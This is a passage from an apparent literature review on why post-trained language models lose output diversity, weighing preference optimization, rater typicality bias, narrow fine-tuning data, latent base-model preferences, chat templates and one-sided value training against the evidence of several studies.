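Slocum and colleagues suggest otherwise with an example in which a person doesn't care which of two synonyms appears in a sentence and chooses each about half the time. They say the optimal model would still use one of them nearly always. This does not follow from their formula, because if $p$ is 0.5 for both words, raising it to any power gives the same value for each, and the model keeps whatever ratio it started with. The example works only if raters lean slightly towards one word.

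In Ansari's study, the post-trained version of gemma-3-4b gave 17 with a probability of 0.9996, while the base model spread its answers almost evenly over 30 numbers. For the objective to produce this, 17 would need a reward advantage of about 11.2β over the other numbers. With β at 0.1, that is 1.12, equivalent to about 75 percent of raters preferring 17 in a direct comparison. With β at 0.01, it is only 0.11, equivalent to 53 percent. (These figures treat the whole of post-training as one round of preference optimization, which it was not.)

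A tiny, meaningless preference, whether from raters or from errors in the reward model, could therefore be enough when β is small. Jiang and colleagues found signs that reward models give different scores to equally good answers to open-ended requests. These errors would probably differ from one reward model to another, which could explain why post-trained models mostly settle on different numbers when the range is large. This is still a guess, because no study described so far has measured how reward models score random numbers.

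The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so it predicts what happens on prompts that appear in training but not how that training affects other prompts. Few raters are likely to have compared random numbers, so any effect on random numbers would probably have to come from training on other prompts. For example, a model that learns to answer confidently on most subjects might also become confident about numbers.

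### Collapse during training

Equal rewards don't always preserve variety in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They tried several values of β with several random seeds, and in all but one of the runs with the standard objective, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers.

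Most of these runs settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred. The optimum keeps the starting model's ratio between answers with equal rewards, so a very lopsided ratio might explain some of these runs. But it cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, because the optimum never reverses the order of two such answers. Something in the training process must have moved those runs away from the optimum.

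*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out its own answers, and likelier answers come up more often. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average, then under idealized training without a KL penalty

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j .$$

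Suppose a model answers 1 with a probability of 0.3, answers 2 with a probability of 0.2, and gives invalid replies half the time. If either number earns a reward of 1 and an invalid reply earns 0, the average reward is 0.5, so both numbers have an advantage of 0.5. The update for 1 is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, but the update for 2 is only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The model comes to favour 1 more, which makes the next update for 1 larger. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* gives a similar explanation for an OpenAI model that kept writing about wedding parties, in which every reward for a wedding pushes its probability higher without limit.

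*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* overstates its case by describing collapse as inevitable even when rewards are equal. If every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the equation predicts no change. It predicts collapse only when some answers, such as invalid ones, earn less and so keep the other answers' advantages positive. A KL penalty also pulls the model back towards its starting ratio, though only weakly when β is small. Random variation in which answers the model tries could cause the remaining collapse, and could explain why some runs settled on 2.

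The paper also reports a test on a simple grid with four equally rewarded regions. A standard reinforcement learning method ended up in only one of them, despite an entropy bonus meant to encourage exploration.

Through this feedback, one process could plausibly narrow every kind of output, since it doesn't need answers to differ in quality, familiarity or political appeal. But the feedback depends on the model learning from its own answers, so it doesn't occur in standard DPO, which uses a fixed collection of response pairs. In West and Potts's tests, the smaller Tulu model still lost 32 points in hide-and-seek after DPO, although a fair reward would be the same for every hiding place.

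A more realistic experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also found little narrowing from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with rewards from a preference model, then tested it on creative questions. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 after, depending on the method, with a standard error of about 0.25. Embedding diversity fell by about an eighth, while variety in wording rose. The experiment shows that optimizing a learned reward can leave the variety of ideas nearly unchanged. It doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of narrowing, because the starting model may already have been an assistant with little variety left to lose.

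### A preference for familiar text

If raters slightly prefer familiar answers, a familiar answer will tend to earn more reward than an unfamiliar one of equal quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* and argue that it is a major cause of narrowing. They draw on psychological research which found that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to judge easily processed text as truer and better.

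They represent the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\epsilon$ is noise that affects all answers to a prompt equally. The middle term uses the base model's probability as a measure of familiarity, since the base model learned from a huge amount of ordinary text. If α is positive, raters favour the more predictable of two equally good answers.

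Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta} .$$

Among answers of equal quality, training raises every base probability to the power γ. Suppose a base model asked for a metaphor about time compares it to a river 40 percent of the time, a thief 20 percent, and four other things 10 percent each. The effective number of answers is 5. With γ at 2, the river's share rises to 67 percent and the effective number falls to 3. With γ at 6.7, the river's share is 99 percent and the effective number is barely more than 1.

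To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response that was more predictable to the base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using another large base model, GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A fairly predictable response was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than a fairly unpredictable one (one standard deviation above and below the average difference in predictability between paired responses).

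This is good evidence that raters favour predictable responses, but it does not quite show that they favour them regardless of quality. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and that one may also be more predictable, so some of the estimated bias could be a reasonable preference for better writing.

Zhang and colleagues examined four other preference datasets, using five base models to measure how predictable each response was. The more predictable response was preferred in 51.6 to 61.7 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no bias. These comparisons did not control for correctness. The rate was about as high in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 judged, as in a human-rated successor to HelpSteer. Either GPT-4 learned the bias from humans or the cause isn't specific to human psychology.

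### How strong the bias is

With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ would be 6.7, enough to eliminate almost all variety among equally good answers. But Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses with the same number of tokens $n$, the exponent should be

$$\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{n\beta} .$$

For a one-token answer this is still 6.7. For a 200-token story it is only 1.03, or 1.29 if β is 0.01.

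An exponent of 1.03 can still matter when stories differ greatly in predictability. If one story's tokens are on average $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, times as likely as another's, the bias multiplies the first story's probability relative to the second's by about 17. The bias could therefore remove strange stories while leaving plenty of variety among conventional ones. That fits the finding that readers like post-trained models' stories, but it doesn't easily explain why 50 of GPT-4's 100 endings for Kafka's story have the policeman suggest the second left.

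The prediction is easier to check for short answers. If γ were near 6.7, preference optimization should leave little more than one effective answer to many requests for a single word. But *The One-Word Census* found that DPO reduced the effective number of answers only from 7.6 to 7.4 in Tulu 3, and from 3.7 to 2.8 in the smaller Olmo model. The HelpSteer estimate probably doesn't apply to one-word answers, which raters seldom compare.

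### Does the bias fit each kind of output?

Preference training fits best as an explanation for narrowed stories and jokes, because many of them are equally good and raters do compare them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that tells the same joke, about a coffee that got mugged, five times.

Preference training could explain the direction in which one-word choices narrow. Oak is a familiar tree, and base models usually rank the most popular answer first, so raising their probabilities to a power would produce the kind of agreement the census found. Preference training could also explain the narrowing of random numbers from 1 to 10, because most base models already favour 7. If a base model gave 7 with a probability of 15 percent and split the rest evenly among the other nine numbers, an exponent of 6.7 would raise that probability to 71 percent.

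Typicality bias poorly explains the results for larger ranges, because it only sharpens the base model's distribution, and sharpening cannot account for the new favourites in Ansari's study. Raters might prefer numbers that look random, which round numbers do not. That would be a different bias, since it can favour numbers that are less likely under the base model.

Typicality bias is harder to apply to opinions, because a typical text need not express a majority view. The base model's probabilities reflect how often people write something and how they phrase it, while a poll measures how many people believe it. If a vocal minority repeats its view in stock phrases, that view could be more predictable than one that most people hold but rarely write about, and typicality bias would then favour it. A bland reply that presents both sides may be more predictable than either view, which could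 help explain the stock answers about whether bugs are real.

HelpSteer doesn't settle this, because matching responses on correctness makes little sense when the question has no correct answer. A direct test would measure raters' politics with pairs of responses that take opposite sides in equally predictable wording. It would also measure their taste for familiar text, using pairs that take the same side but differ in how predictable the wording is.

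On multiple-choice surveys, typicality bias would raise a small base model's answer probabilities to a power, which would strengthen its habit of choosing option A without creating an opinion. Post-trained models instead concentrate on particular answers, often popular ones, judging by Sorensen and colleagues' shuffling test.

The amplification of majorities fits opinions much better. It predicts that the model will settle on the stance most raters prefer, and more strongly when β is smaller. If raters slightly prefer balanced answers, the model should present both sides nearly every time. On questions where raters split almost exactly in half, its answers should stay varied unless β is very small. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing a model's answers with its raters' judgements, but developers rarely publish those.

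Preference optimization could narrow every kind of output in the same way, because a small β magnifies any difference in reward. For opinions, the differences would come from raters' views; for stories, from a taste for the familiar; and for numbers, perhaps from errors in the reward model. This is closest to hypothesis (b). Raising β should widen the range of every kind of output that the training affects, while a more balanced group of raters should widen the range of opinions but have little effect on numbers.

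### Narrowing before preference optimization

An objection to all of these explanations is that much of the narrowing happens before preference optimization. In both Olmo 3 lines with supervised fine-tuning, stories and answers to value questions lost most of their variety during that stage, before any DPO. The formula starts from the model that enters preference optimization, so it cannot explain why that model had already lost variety. The survey answers of Alpaca and the first Tulu model narrowed without any preference optimization.

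Zhang and colleagues accept part of this, noting that supervised fine-tuning can limit diversity through overfitting and that rigid chat templates can restrict it further. They say typicality bias makes these problems worse. Their claim that typicality bias is a fundamental cause is harder to support for models that lost most of their variety before they were trained on raters' preferences.

However, preferences can enter training earlier, because developers sometimes select example responses by rating them, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning on highly rated outputs approximates training towards a high-reward target. A preference for familiar text could therefore influence a model that never went through RLHF or DPO.

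One round of selection has a much weaker effect than a small β. Suppose raters give top marks to 30 percent of conventional stories and 20 percent of unusual ones. If the two kinds were equally common before selection, 60 percent of the selected stories would be conventional, and a model that copied them faithfully would still write unusual stories 40 percent of the time. The effect would compound over repeated rounds, and after five the conventional share would reach 88 percent.

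Example responses copied from post-trained models, like many of Olmo's, could also pass on the effects of preference training to a model fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning a base model on responses that people wrote and nobody selected by rating would test this. If the model's stories, numbers and opinions still narrow as much, preference training cannot be the common cause.

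## Checking supervised fine-tuning and the base model as the common cause

According to the narrow-data account, a model may learn a narrow range of content if the example responses in supervised fine-tuning cover only that range. The latent-preference account traces the narrowing to pretraining, the training that produces the base model. A latent preference is an answer that the base model already ranks high but gives often only under some prompts. On this account, fine-tuning makes the model give that answer nearly every time.

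Neither account involves anything specific to stories, numbers or opinions, so either could describe the single cause in hypothesis (a). More varied fine-tuning examples should help if the fine-tuning data causes the narrowing, but may do little if the preference was already in the base model.

### Larger models and closer imitation

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model then labelled each story with one word for each of eight attributes: summary, main character's name, location, genre, narrative structure, cultural context, type of world and imagery. The researchers calculated the entropy of the labels for each attribute and averaged the eight figures. A model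 that set every story in a village would score zero for location, even if it described the village differently each time.

Story variety increased with model size in base models but mostly decreased with size in post-trained models. Asking a post-trained model to brainstorm first, or to write several stories in one reply, did not make its stories as varied as the base model's.

Springer and colleagues think larger models lose more variety because they can imitate the fine-tuning examples more closely. In their fine-tuning runs, the models that best predicted unseen examples from the same source wrote the least varied stories. Adding examples also reduced variety. If all the examples come from one narrow source, each extra one helps the model match it.

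The trend across sizes is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta and Alibaba also used preference optimization on the post-trained models. When Springer and colleagues trained three smaller models themselves, using only supervised fine-tuning, the entropy of the stories was nearly flat across sizes, at 6.86, 6.64 and 6.88 from the smallest model to the largest.

A controlled experiment supports the narrow-data account much better. The researchers used SimpleStories, a collection of synthetic short stories with labels for topic and persona, to build training sets of about 200,000 stories each. The topics were evenly spread over 5, 14 or 48 possibilities, and in other sets the personas were spread over 8, 12 or 23. Models fine-tuned on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. If fine-tuning only brought out the base model's favourites, the number of topics in the data should have made little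 difference. (This was a favourable test, since the models trained on nothing but stories and then wrote stories. Ordinary fine-tuning data covers many other tasks.)

A model could also end up narrower than its examples. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that fine-tuning neglects rare patterns in the data and erodes knowledge from pretraining. They changed the training objective in two ways to counter this:

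- Tokens that the model predicts badly get more weight. With one typical setting, a correct token to which the model gives a probability of 0.2 counts about 40 times as much as one at 0.9.
- The objective scores a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, so the real ones can stay flatter. If the sharpening squares and rescales them, the copy reaches 99 percent on one of two tokens when the model itself is only at 91 percent.

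They report more varied output from the same data without a loss of quality. If so, how much variety a model loses depends on how it learns from the examples as well as on the examples themselves.

### Protecting the choice of content

Springer and colleagues also designed a remedy, which they call annotation-anchored training. It treats a response as two decisions, what to write about and how to write it. If $z$ stands for the content, the distribution of responses $y$ to a prompt $x$ in the fine-tuning data is

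$$P^*(y\mid x)=\sum_z R^*(z\mid x)\,Q^*(y\mid x,z).$$

Here $R^*$ describes what content appears in the examples and $Q^*$ describes how it is expressed. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model both. The remedy is meant to teach $Q^*$ while keeping the more varied choice of content that the model learned in pretraining.

1. During pretraining, the developer puts short tags before each passage of a document, naming such things as its topic, location and characters. The model learns to predict the tags as well as the text.
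2. During fine-tuning, the tags for each example response go between the prompt and the response. The model trains on the response but not on the tags, which should leave its choice of tags much as it was.
3. When someone uses the model, it writes tags first and then a response to fit them. In one published example, it picked Baghdad as the location and a character called Mir Hussein before starting the story.

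The table gives the average entropy of the story labels for three sizes of model.

| Version | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same, but writing no tags in use | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

At the largest size, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the entropy by 1.68 and the remedy by 0.26, so the remedy prevented about 85 percent of the loss. If these entropies are in bits, the effective number of labels per attribute fell from about 380 to 120 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 315 with the remedy. With the remedy, average scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about a point and a half of the ordinary model's.

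The main drawback is that the remedy has to begin in pretraining. When the researchers used the tags only in fine-tuning, on a base model trained without them, most of the benefit disappeared. Developers therefore can't use this remedy to fix the models they already have.

The result shows that most of the lost variety was in the choice of content, and that a fine-tuned model can still write about unusual content when something else chooses it. It doesn't show why the choice narrowed, because protecting the base model's range of content would work just as well if fine-tuning had fixed the model on a latent preference. Springer and colleagues tested the method on stories and three collections of open-ended requests, but not on opinions or random numbers.

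### A hundred ways to open the reply

The most detailed support for the latent-preference account comes from tests of random choices. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) gave OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 models 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or picking a prime number under 50. They started each reply with one of 100 openings, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each combination of model, task and opening.

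The base models' answers depended heavily on the opening. When the models were asked for a digit, one opening produced mostly 7s and another favoured 1. After supervised fine-tuning, all 100 openings gave nearly the same distribution of answers. It resembled a distribution that the base model had produced under one particular opening. Samanta and colleagues call that earlier distribution the seed, by analogy with the seed of a crystal. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly shifted more probability onto the seed's likeliest answers. The clearest exception was the range from 1 to 500, where those answers lost probability.

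To find the seed, the researchers compared every base distribution with the fine-tuned ones and took the one with the smallest average squared difference. They then calculated

$$r_d=\frac{\text{largest difference between the seed and any fine-tuned distribution}}{\text{largest difference between the seed and any base distribution}} .$$

A low ratio means every fine-tuned distribution is close to the seed while at least one base distribution is far from it. The ratio fell sharply after supervised fine-tuning.

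The evidence that the models lost sensitivity to the opening is convincing, but part of that loss is desirable, since a perfect random number generator would also ignore whether its reply began with "Yeet!". The problem is that the models converged on an uneven distribution.

It is less certain that this distribution was already in the base model. Samanta and colleagues chose the seed after fine-tuning by taking the closest match among 100 candidates, and some candidate will always be closest. They don't report how close a match they would have found among 100 distributions from an unrelated source. Predicting the seed before fine-tuning would be a much harder test, which they leave for future work.

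They did find that a seed from one family's base model could predict where the other family's fine-tuned models would settle. They take this as a sign that the seed depends on the task and on language data in general, not on the particular model. But if another model's base distributions work too, the match may be weak evidence about what fine-tuning drew from a model's own base distributions. Similar fine-tuning examples could also have led both families to similar numbers, because the Allen Institute for AI developed both and fine-tuned OLMo 2 on a variant of the Tulu 3 data.

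The method also failed to find a seed for random colour names or one-word metaphors about time, which are closer to ordinary creative requests.

### Planting metaphors in the training data

Fortier and colleagues tested the latent-preference account by changing the training data. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, which taught it to answer in the form "[topic] is a [comparison]". None of the 30 concerned the five topics they later tested (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The model still favoured one comparison for four of the five, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia, and these preferences can't have come from the metaphor examples.

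Next, they planted one metaphor per topic in the training data and sampled 100 metaphors for each topic. When the planted metaphor was already the model's most common one, it made up 48 to 92 percent of the answers, depending on the topic. When it had been the sixth most common, it made up 1 to 12 percent. The model never adopted implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a favourite but not introduce one. Their next experiment suggests that this is too strong, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor once the data contained five to seven copies of it. Seven copies are less than 1 percent of that small training set, and a set copied from a few chat models could easily repeat a popular idea more often than that. It is safer to conclude that a model needs far fewer examples to learn an answer it already had a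 reasonable chance of giving.

The researchers also suggest that more varied data might not solve the problem, but one of their checks gives some evidence against this. They repeated the experiment while updating all of the model's parameters, instead of training only a small added set as in the main runs. The model again never used the planted food comparisons, but the share of its usual comparison fell from an average of about 43 percent across the five topics to 26 percent. For nostalgia, the photograph's share fell from 79 percent to 32. One strange example per topic seems to have made the model rely less on its usual comparisons, even though it didn't copy the example. The drop was smaller in the main runs, from 39 percent to 32, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

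### An assistant's opening in a base model

If a base model already has a latent preference, the right prompt should bring it out without fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models the start of a sentence, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and got varied continuations. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87 percent of samples, while Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85 percent and Qwen3 in 76 percent. The effect was weaker for other topics. For hope, the most common comparison appeared in only about a third of each model's answers.

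So a base model can be nearly as repetitive as an assistant when the text looks like an assistant's reply. But its most common answer is not always the most common one after post-training. The smaller Olmo 3 base model most often compared time to a thief, while the published replies from post-trained Olmo 3 models, at two sizes and after each of three stages, all compare it to a river. There is only one reply for each model at each stage, but the agreement is unlikely to be chance, because the river is also the dominant comparison among post-trained models in other studies.

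The examples in a prompt also changed the base model's metaphors. When the prompt gave three well-known metaphors, 82 percent of the model's metaphors about time compared it to a river and 17 percent to a thief. When the prompt gave three less conventional ones, 27 percent used a river and most of the rest were spread over 26 other comparisons. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several latent preferences, and that the prompt or the fine-tuning data affects which one appears. Their suggestion agrees with much of the narrow-data account.

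Recent pretraining text contains replies written by chat models, which also makes it harder to attribute these preferences to pretraining itself. Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 in particular was trained on many such replies. A base model prompted with "Sure! Happy to help." may therefore be imitating earlier assistants, including whatever narrowing their post-training caused. Repeating the test on a base model whose training text predates chat assistants would help show whether the preferences arise without such replies.

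### The chat template

Developers wrap each fine-tuning example in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself triggers narrow answers. They gave five post-trained models the same requests with and without the template. One request, repeated 1,024 times, was for random news. Without the template, the headlines covered sport, health, politics and other subjects, but with it, nearly all were about science.

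Responses were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For one set of story openings, removing the template doubled the average embedding distance between Llama 3 8B's continuations, from 0.19 to 0.38. It also raised the distance from 0.39 to 0.56 in a Tulu 3 model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, so preference optimization isn't needed to produce the effect.

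Yun and colleagues then removed the template in steps. Replacing its markers with meaningless ones made the output only a little more varied. Plain labels such as "user" and "assistant" still gave less varied output than the instruction alone. With the full template, the model's uncertainty about the next token was also lower early in the response, which suggests that the response's direction is set sooner.

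Some of the extra variety may be useless because, without a template, a model may continue the instruction as text instead of following it. The study also included no base models, so it can't show how much of the original variety came back.

Even so, the results make it unlikely that fine-tuning simply erases the base model's range. Much of that range seems to remain but appear less often when the model acts as an assistant. This agrees with the effect of "Sure! Happy to help." on base models. It is also what we would expect from the narrow-data account, because if all the training examples inside a template are narrow, a model could learn to be narrow inside that template.

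### Does the base model predict the favourite?

The two accounts differ most clearly over where a fine-tuned model's favourite answer comes from, and random numbers offer the cleanest comparison. In Ansari's study, the favourite number from 1 to 30 stayed the same after post-training in only 3 of 15 pairs of models. This seems to directly contradict Samanta and colleagues, who found the fine-tuned distribution already present in the base model.

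The contradiction may come from the prompts. Ansari gave every base model the same two worked examples, while Samanta and colleagues tried 100 openings. OLMo 2 7B appears in both studies. With Ansari's prompt, its most common number changed from 19 in the base model to 17 after tuning, but another opening might have made 17 the base model's most common number too. So Ansari's result rules out only the simplest form of the latent-preference account, in which a base model has one favourite number and keeps it after tuning. The base model could still have a preference that only some prompts bring out.

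But the latent-preference account is hard to refute if a match with any of 100 openings counts as support. A base model with enough different distributions will have one that resembles almost any outcome. Researchers could make the test fair by applying Ansari's direct calculation to all 100 openings in all 15 pairs. If the account is right, a post-trained model should match its own base model's distributions better than those of unrelated base models. Researchers could also choose the best opening using half of the tasks and check whether it predicts the results on the other half.

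Whether supervised fine-tuning introduces convergence or only reveals it is partly a matter of degree. Fortier and colleagues showed that existing preferences make some answers much easier to learn, and Springer and colleagues showed that the range of the examples affects the range of the output. The Olmo 3 results agree with Springer's experiment, since the model's two lines lost different amounts of variety when fine-tuned on different data. These findings best fit an account in which the base model strongly influences which answer becomes dominant, while the data affects how dominant it becomes and can sometimes change which answer it is.

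### What the accounts predict for opinions

Neither the experiments on latent preferences nor Springer and colleagues' controlled test included contested questions. The closest evidence comes from *Value Drifts*, by Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and on Alpaca, a synthetic set of mostly practical tasks. They then asked the models 550 questions about 11 contested topics, collected five answers to each and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

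The same base model took different stances depending on the dataset used to fine-tune it. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the average probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the neutral answers to GPT-3.5, which wrote the WildChat replies and tended to avoid taking sides.

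Later preference optimization on a standard data set usually changed the stances less, though support for action on climate change rose by as much as 0.27 with one method. The preferred and rejected responses in such data mostly expressed similar values, so they provided little training signal for changing the stances. When the researchers built pairs that differed in values, preference optimization could change the model's stance.

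This is good evidence that fine-tuning data affects a model's average opinion, but much weaker evidence about the variety of its answers. The published figures average over all the questions on a topic, so a model that is 60 percent neutral on immigration might vary its answers to every question, or might answer each question the same way every time, with 60 percent of those answers neutral. The study also set aside the influence of pretraining. A base model that sometimes gives neutral answers and sometimes supportive ones may have both as latent preferences, with the fine-tuning data determining which one dominates.

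A sharper test would fine-tune copies of one base model on examples whose stances the researchers control. The accounts would then predict different results.

| Test | Narrow-data account | Latent-preference account |
|---|---|---|
| Give the base model an assistant-style opening | Its answers stay divided on most contested questions | It already concentrates on the stance that the fine-tuned model will take |
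| Split the example stances 60/40 in one data set and 95/5 in another | The 60/40 data leaves the model's answers more varied | Both models become about equally concentrated |
| Use two data sets with opposite majority stances | Each model takes the side of its own data | Both models take the side that the base model favours, unless the other side appears very often |

The answers should be in free text, so that a base model's habit of choosing option A doesn't pass for a latent preference.

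The narrow-data account also implies that a larger model should lose more variety of opinion than a smaller one trained on the same examples. Results from the Llama 2 Chat models weakly support this. Their base versions had almost the same entropy on the GlobalOpinionQA questions, but the larger Chat model ended with somewhat less than the smaller one. This is only one comparison, and both Chat models had also been through RLHF.

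If the narrow-data account holds for opinions, hypotheses (a) and (c) become harder to tell apart. A single mechanism, imitation of examples, would narrow every kind of output, as (a) requires, but it would narrow each kind only as far as that kind's examples were narrow. A developer could fine-tune a model on thousands of different stories and on political answers that all take the same position, and its opinions would collapse while its stories stayed varied. Someone who examined only the finished model would see what (c) predicts. The latent-preference account makes this split less likely, because fine-tuning on almost any assistant-style examples should bring out the base model's favourites in both stories and opinions.

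## Checking causes that would affect only opinions

Raters and developers often have a reason to want a particular answer to a political question. A rater who supports a tax may mark down a response that attacks it, and a company may not want its assistant to endorse a candidate. Hypothesis (c), that opinions narrow for a separate reason, is based on motives like these, which do not apply to random numbers.

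The contrast between text-davinci-003's survey answers and its random numbers gives (c) some support. The main evidence against (c) is that Olmo 3's stories and its answers to value questions lost most of their variety at the same stage of training, though that stage could include a cause that affects only opinions.

There are three plausible candidates, and they predict different things.

| Possible cause | Opinions | Random numbers | Stories |
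|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the people who write and rate training data | Answers move towards the side those people favour, most of all where they agree | No effect | Little effect, except on political or moral themes |
| Developers' rules on contested topics | Answers gather on balance or restraint, mainly on topics the rules cover | No effect | Little effect |
| Training the model to speak as one character | Answers settle into one person's set of views, on uncontested subjects too | The character may have a favourite | The character may have favourite names and themes |

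### The views of writers and raters

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions text-davinci-003 matched best resembled OpenAI's raters. This only suggests that the raters influenced the model's opinions, because the pretraining text may over-represent the same groups.

Developers publish little about what their current raters believe. To get views on its rules for models, OpenAI has asked people in several countries, about a third of them in the US, to review responses to prompts where the ideal behaviour may be subjective. We can't infer from their views what the people who rate training data think.

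Raters' views can narrow a model's answers only if one side has a majority, though preference optimization can amplify even a small one.

### Training a model on one side of a value

Dierking and colleagues tested this kind of cause by controlling which side the training data took. They used CDEval, a collection of 2,953 everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers each, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The questions cover six cultural-value dimensions based on the work of the psychologist Geert Hofstede:

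- accepting hierarchy or preferring equal standing
- individual autonomy or loyalty to a group
- predictability or flexibility
- competitive success or care and quality of life
- long-term or short-term benefits
- enjoyment or restraint

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, or pole, which gave 12 runs for every model and method. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They trained on 1,417 of the questions and kept 1,536 for testing, including every question about work or family.

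The main measure of default behaviour was the share of test questions on which a model gave the trained side the higher probability when the prompt requested no viewpoint. This share starts at 50 percent by design, because it is averaged over training runs towards each side. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.1's share was 100 percent on new questions about familiar topics and 99 percent on questions about work and family.

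The spread to work and family suggests that training changed the value itself. Models trained to favour the group over the individual in questions about education, lifestyle and other subjects did the same in situations that were not in their training, which would not have happened if they had only memorized answers. The effect also appeared when the models answered in their own words, although they had trained only on multiple-choice questions. A language model judge rated Llama's written answers 6.09 on a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is entirely on the trained side. The simplest explanation is that the models came to give more weight to one side of the value wherever it was relevant.

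GPT-4 wrote all the questions, so answer options on the same side may share a tone or vocabulary, and a model could learn to prefer that rather than the opinions themselves. This is less likely to be the full explanation because the models' written answers also changed, and there they had no options to choose between.

The main measure also records which side a model favors, not how much its answers vary. A model would score 100 percent whether it gave the trained side a probability of 51 percent or 99.9 percent on every question. The researchers collected only one written answer per question, so the written answers can't show repetition either. The results therefore show where a model's opinions move, and are hard to compare with the losses of entropy in surveys and random numbers.

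### Weaker penalties and divided raters

RLHF moved the default further when the KL penalty was weaker. The final Llama models favoured the trained side on 57 percent of questions when β was 0.1 and on 91 percent when it was 0.01. These figures would be different with larger or smaller rewards. The figure for 0.1 is also uncertain, because those models put only 13 percent of their probability on the two answer letters. DPO moved GPT-4.1 mini's default almost completely to the trained side at every β the researchers tried.

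To imitate disagreement among raters, Dierking and colleagues repeated the RLHF runs after reversing the preferred answer on a random 25 or 45 percent of the training questions. With the weakest penalty, the trained side won on 92 percent of test questions when no answers were reversed, 93 percent when 25 percent were reversed and 70 percent when 45 percent were reversed.

The reward models' scores explain much of this pattern. Reward models trained on the 75/25 split scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question, even though a quarter of the judgements went the other way. Those trained on the 55/45 split did so on only about two-thirds of the test questions, close to the final model's 70 percent. A clearly lopsided group of raters could therefore have almost the same effect as a unanimous one, while a nearly balanced group would have a much smaller effect.

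The imitation isn't exact, because each training question had only one judgement, whereas real raters can disagree about the same question. The reward model learned which side usually won and applied that in every case.

### Default behaviour and the ability to take the other side

A narrow default would matter less if users could easily get another view by asking for it. To test this, the researchers described one side of a value and told the model to answer accordingly. They counted a question as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both sides.

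They also wanted to know why steering failed. A model might no longer be able to tell which answer fitted the requested view, or it might still be able to tell but refuse to give that answer. To distinguish between these explanations, they used a recognition test in which the model read a description of a view and picked which of the two answers matched it. Again, a question counted only if the model was right for both sides. Finally, they fine-tuned the one-sided Llama models on recognition questions alone.

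| Measure for Llama 3.1 | Start | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answers on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable questions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognized questions | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Default in written answers (4 balanced, 7 trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Following instructions in written answers (7 fully) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

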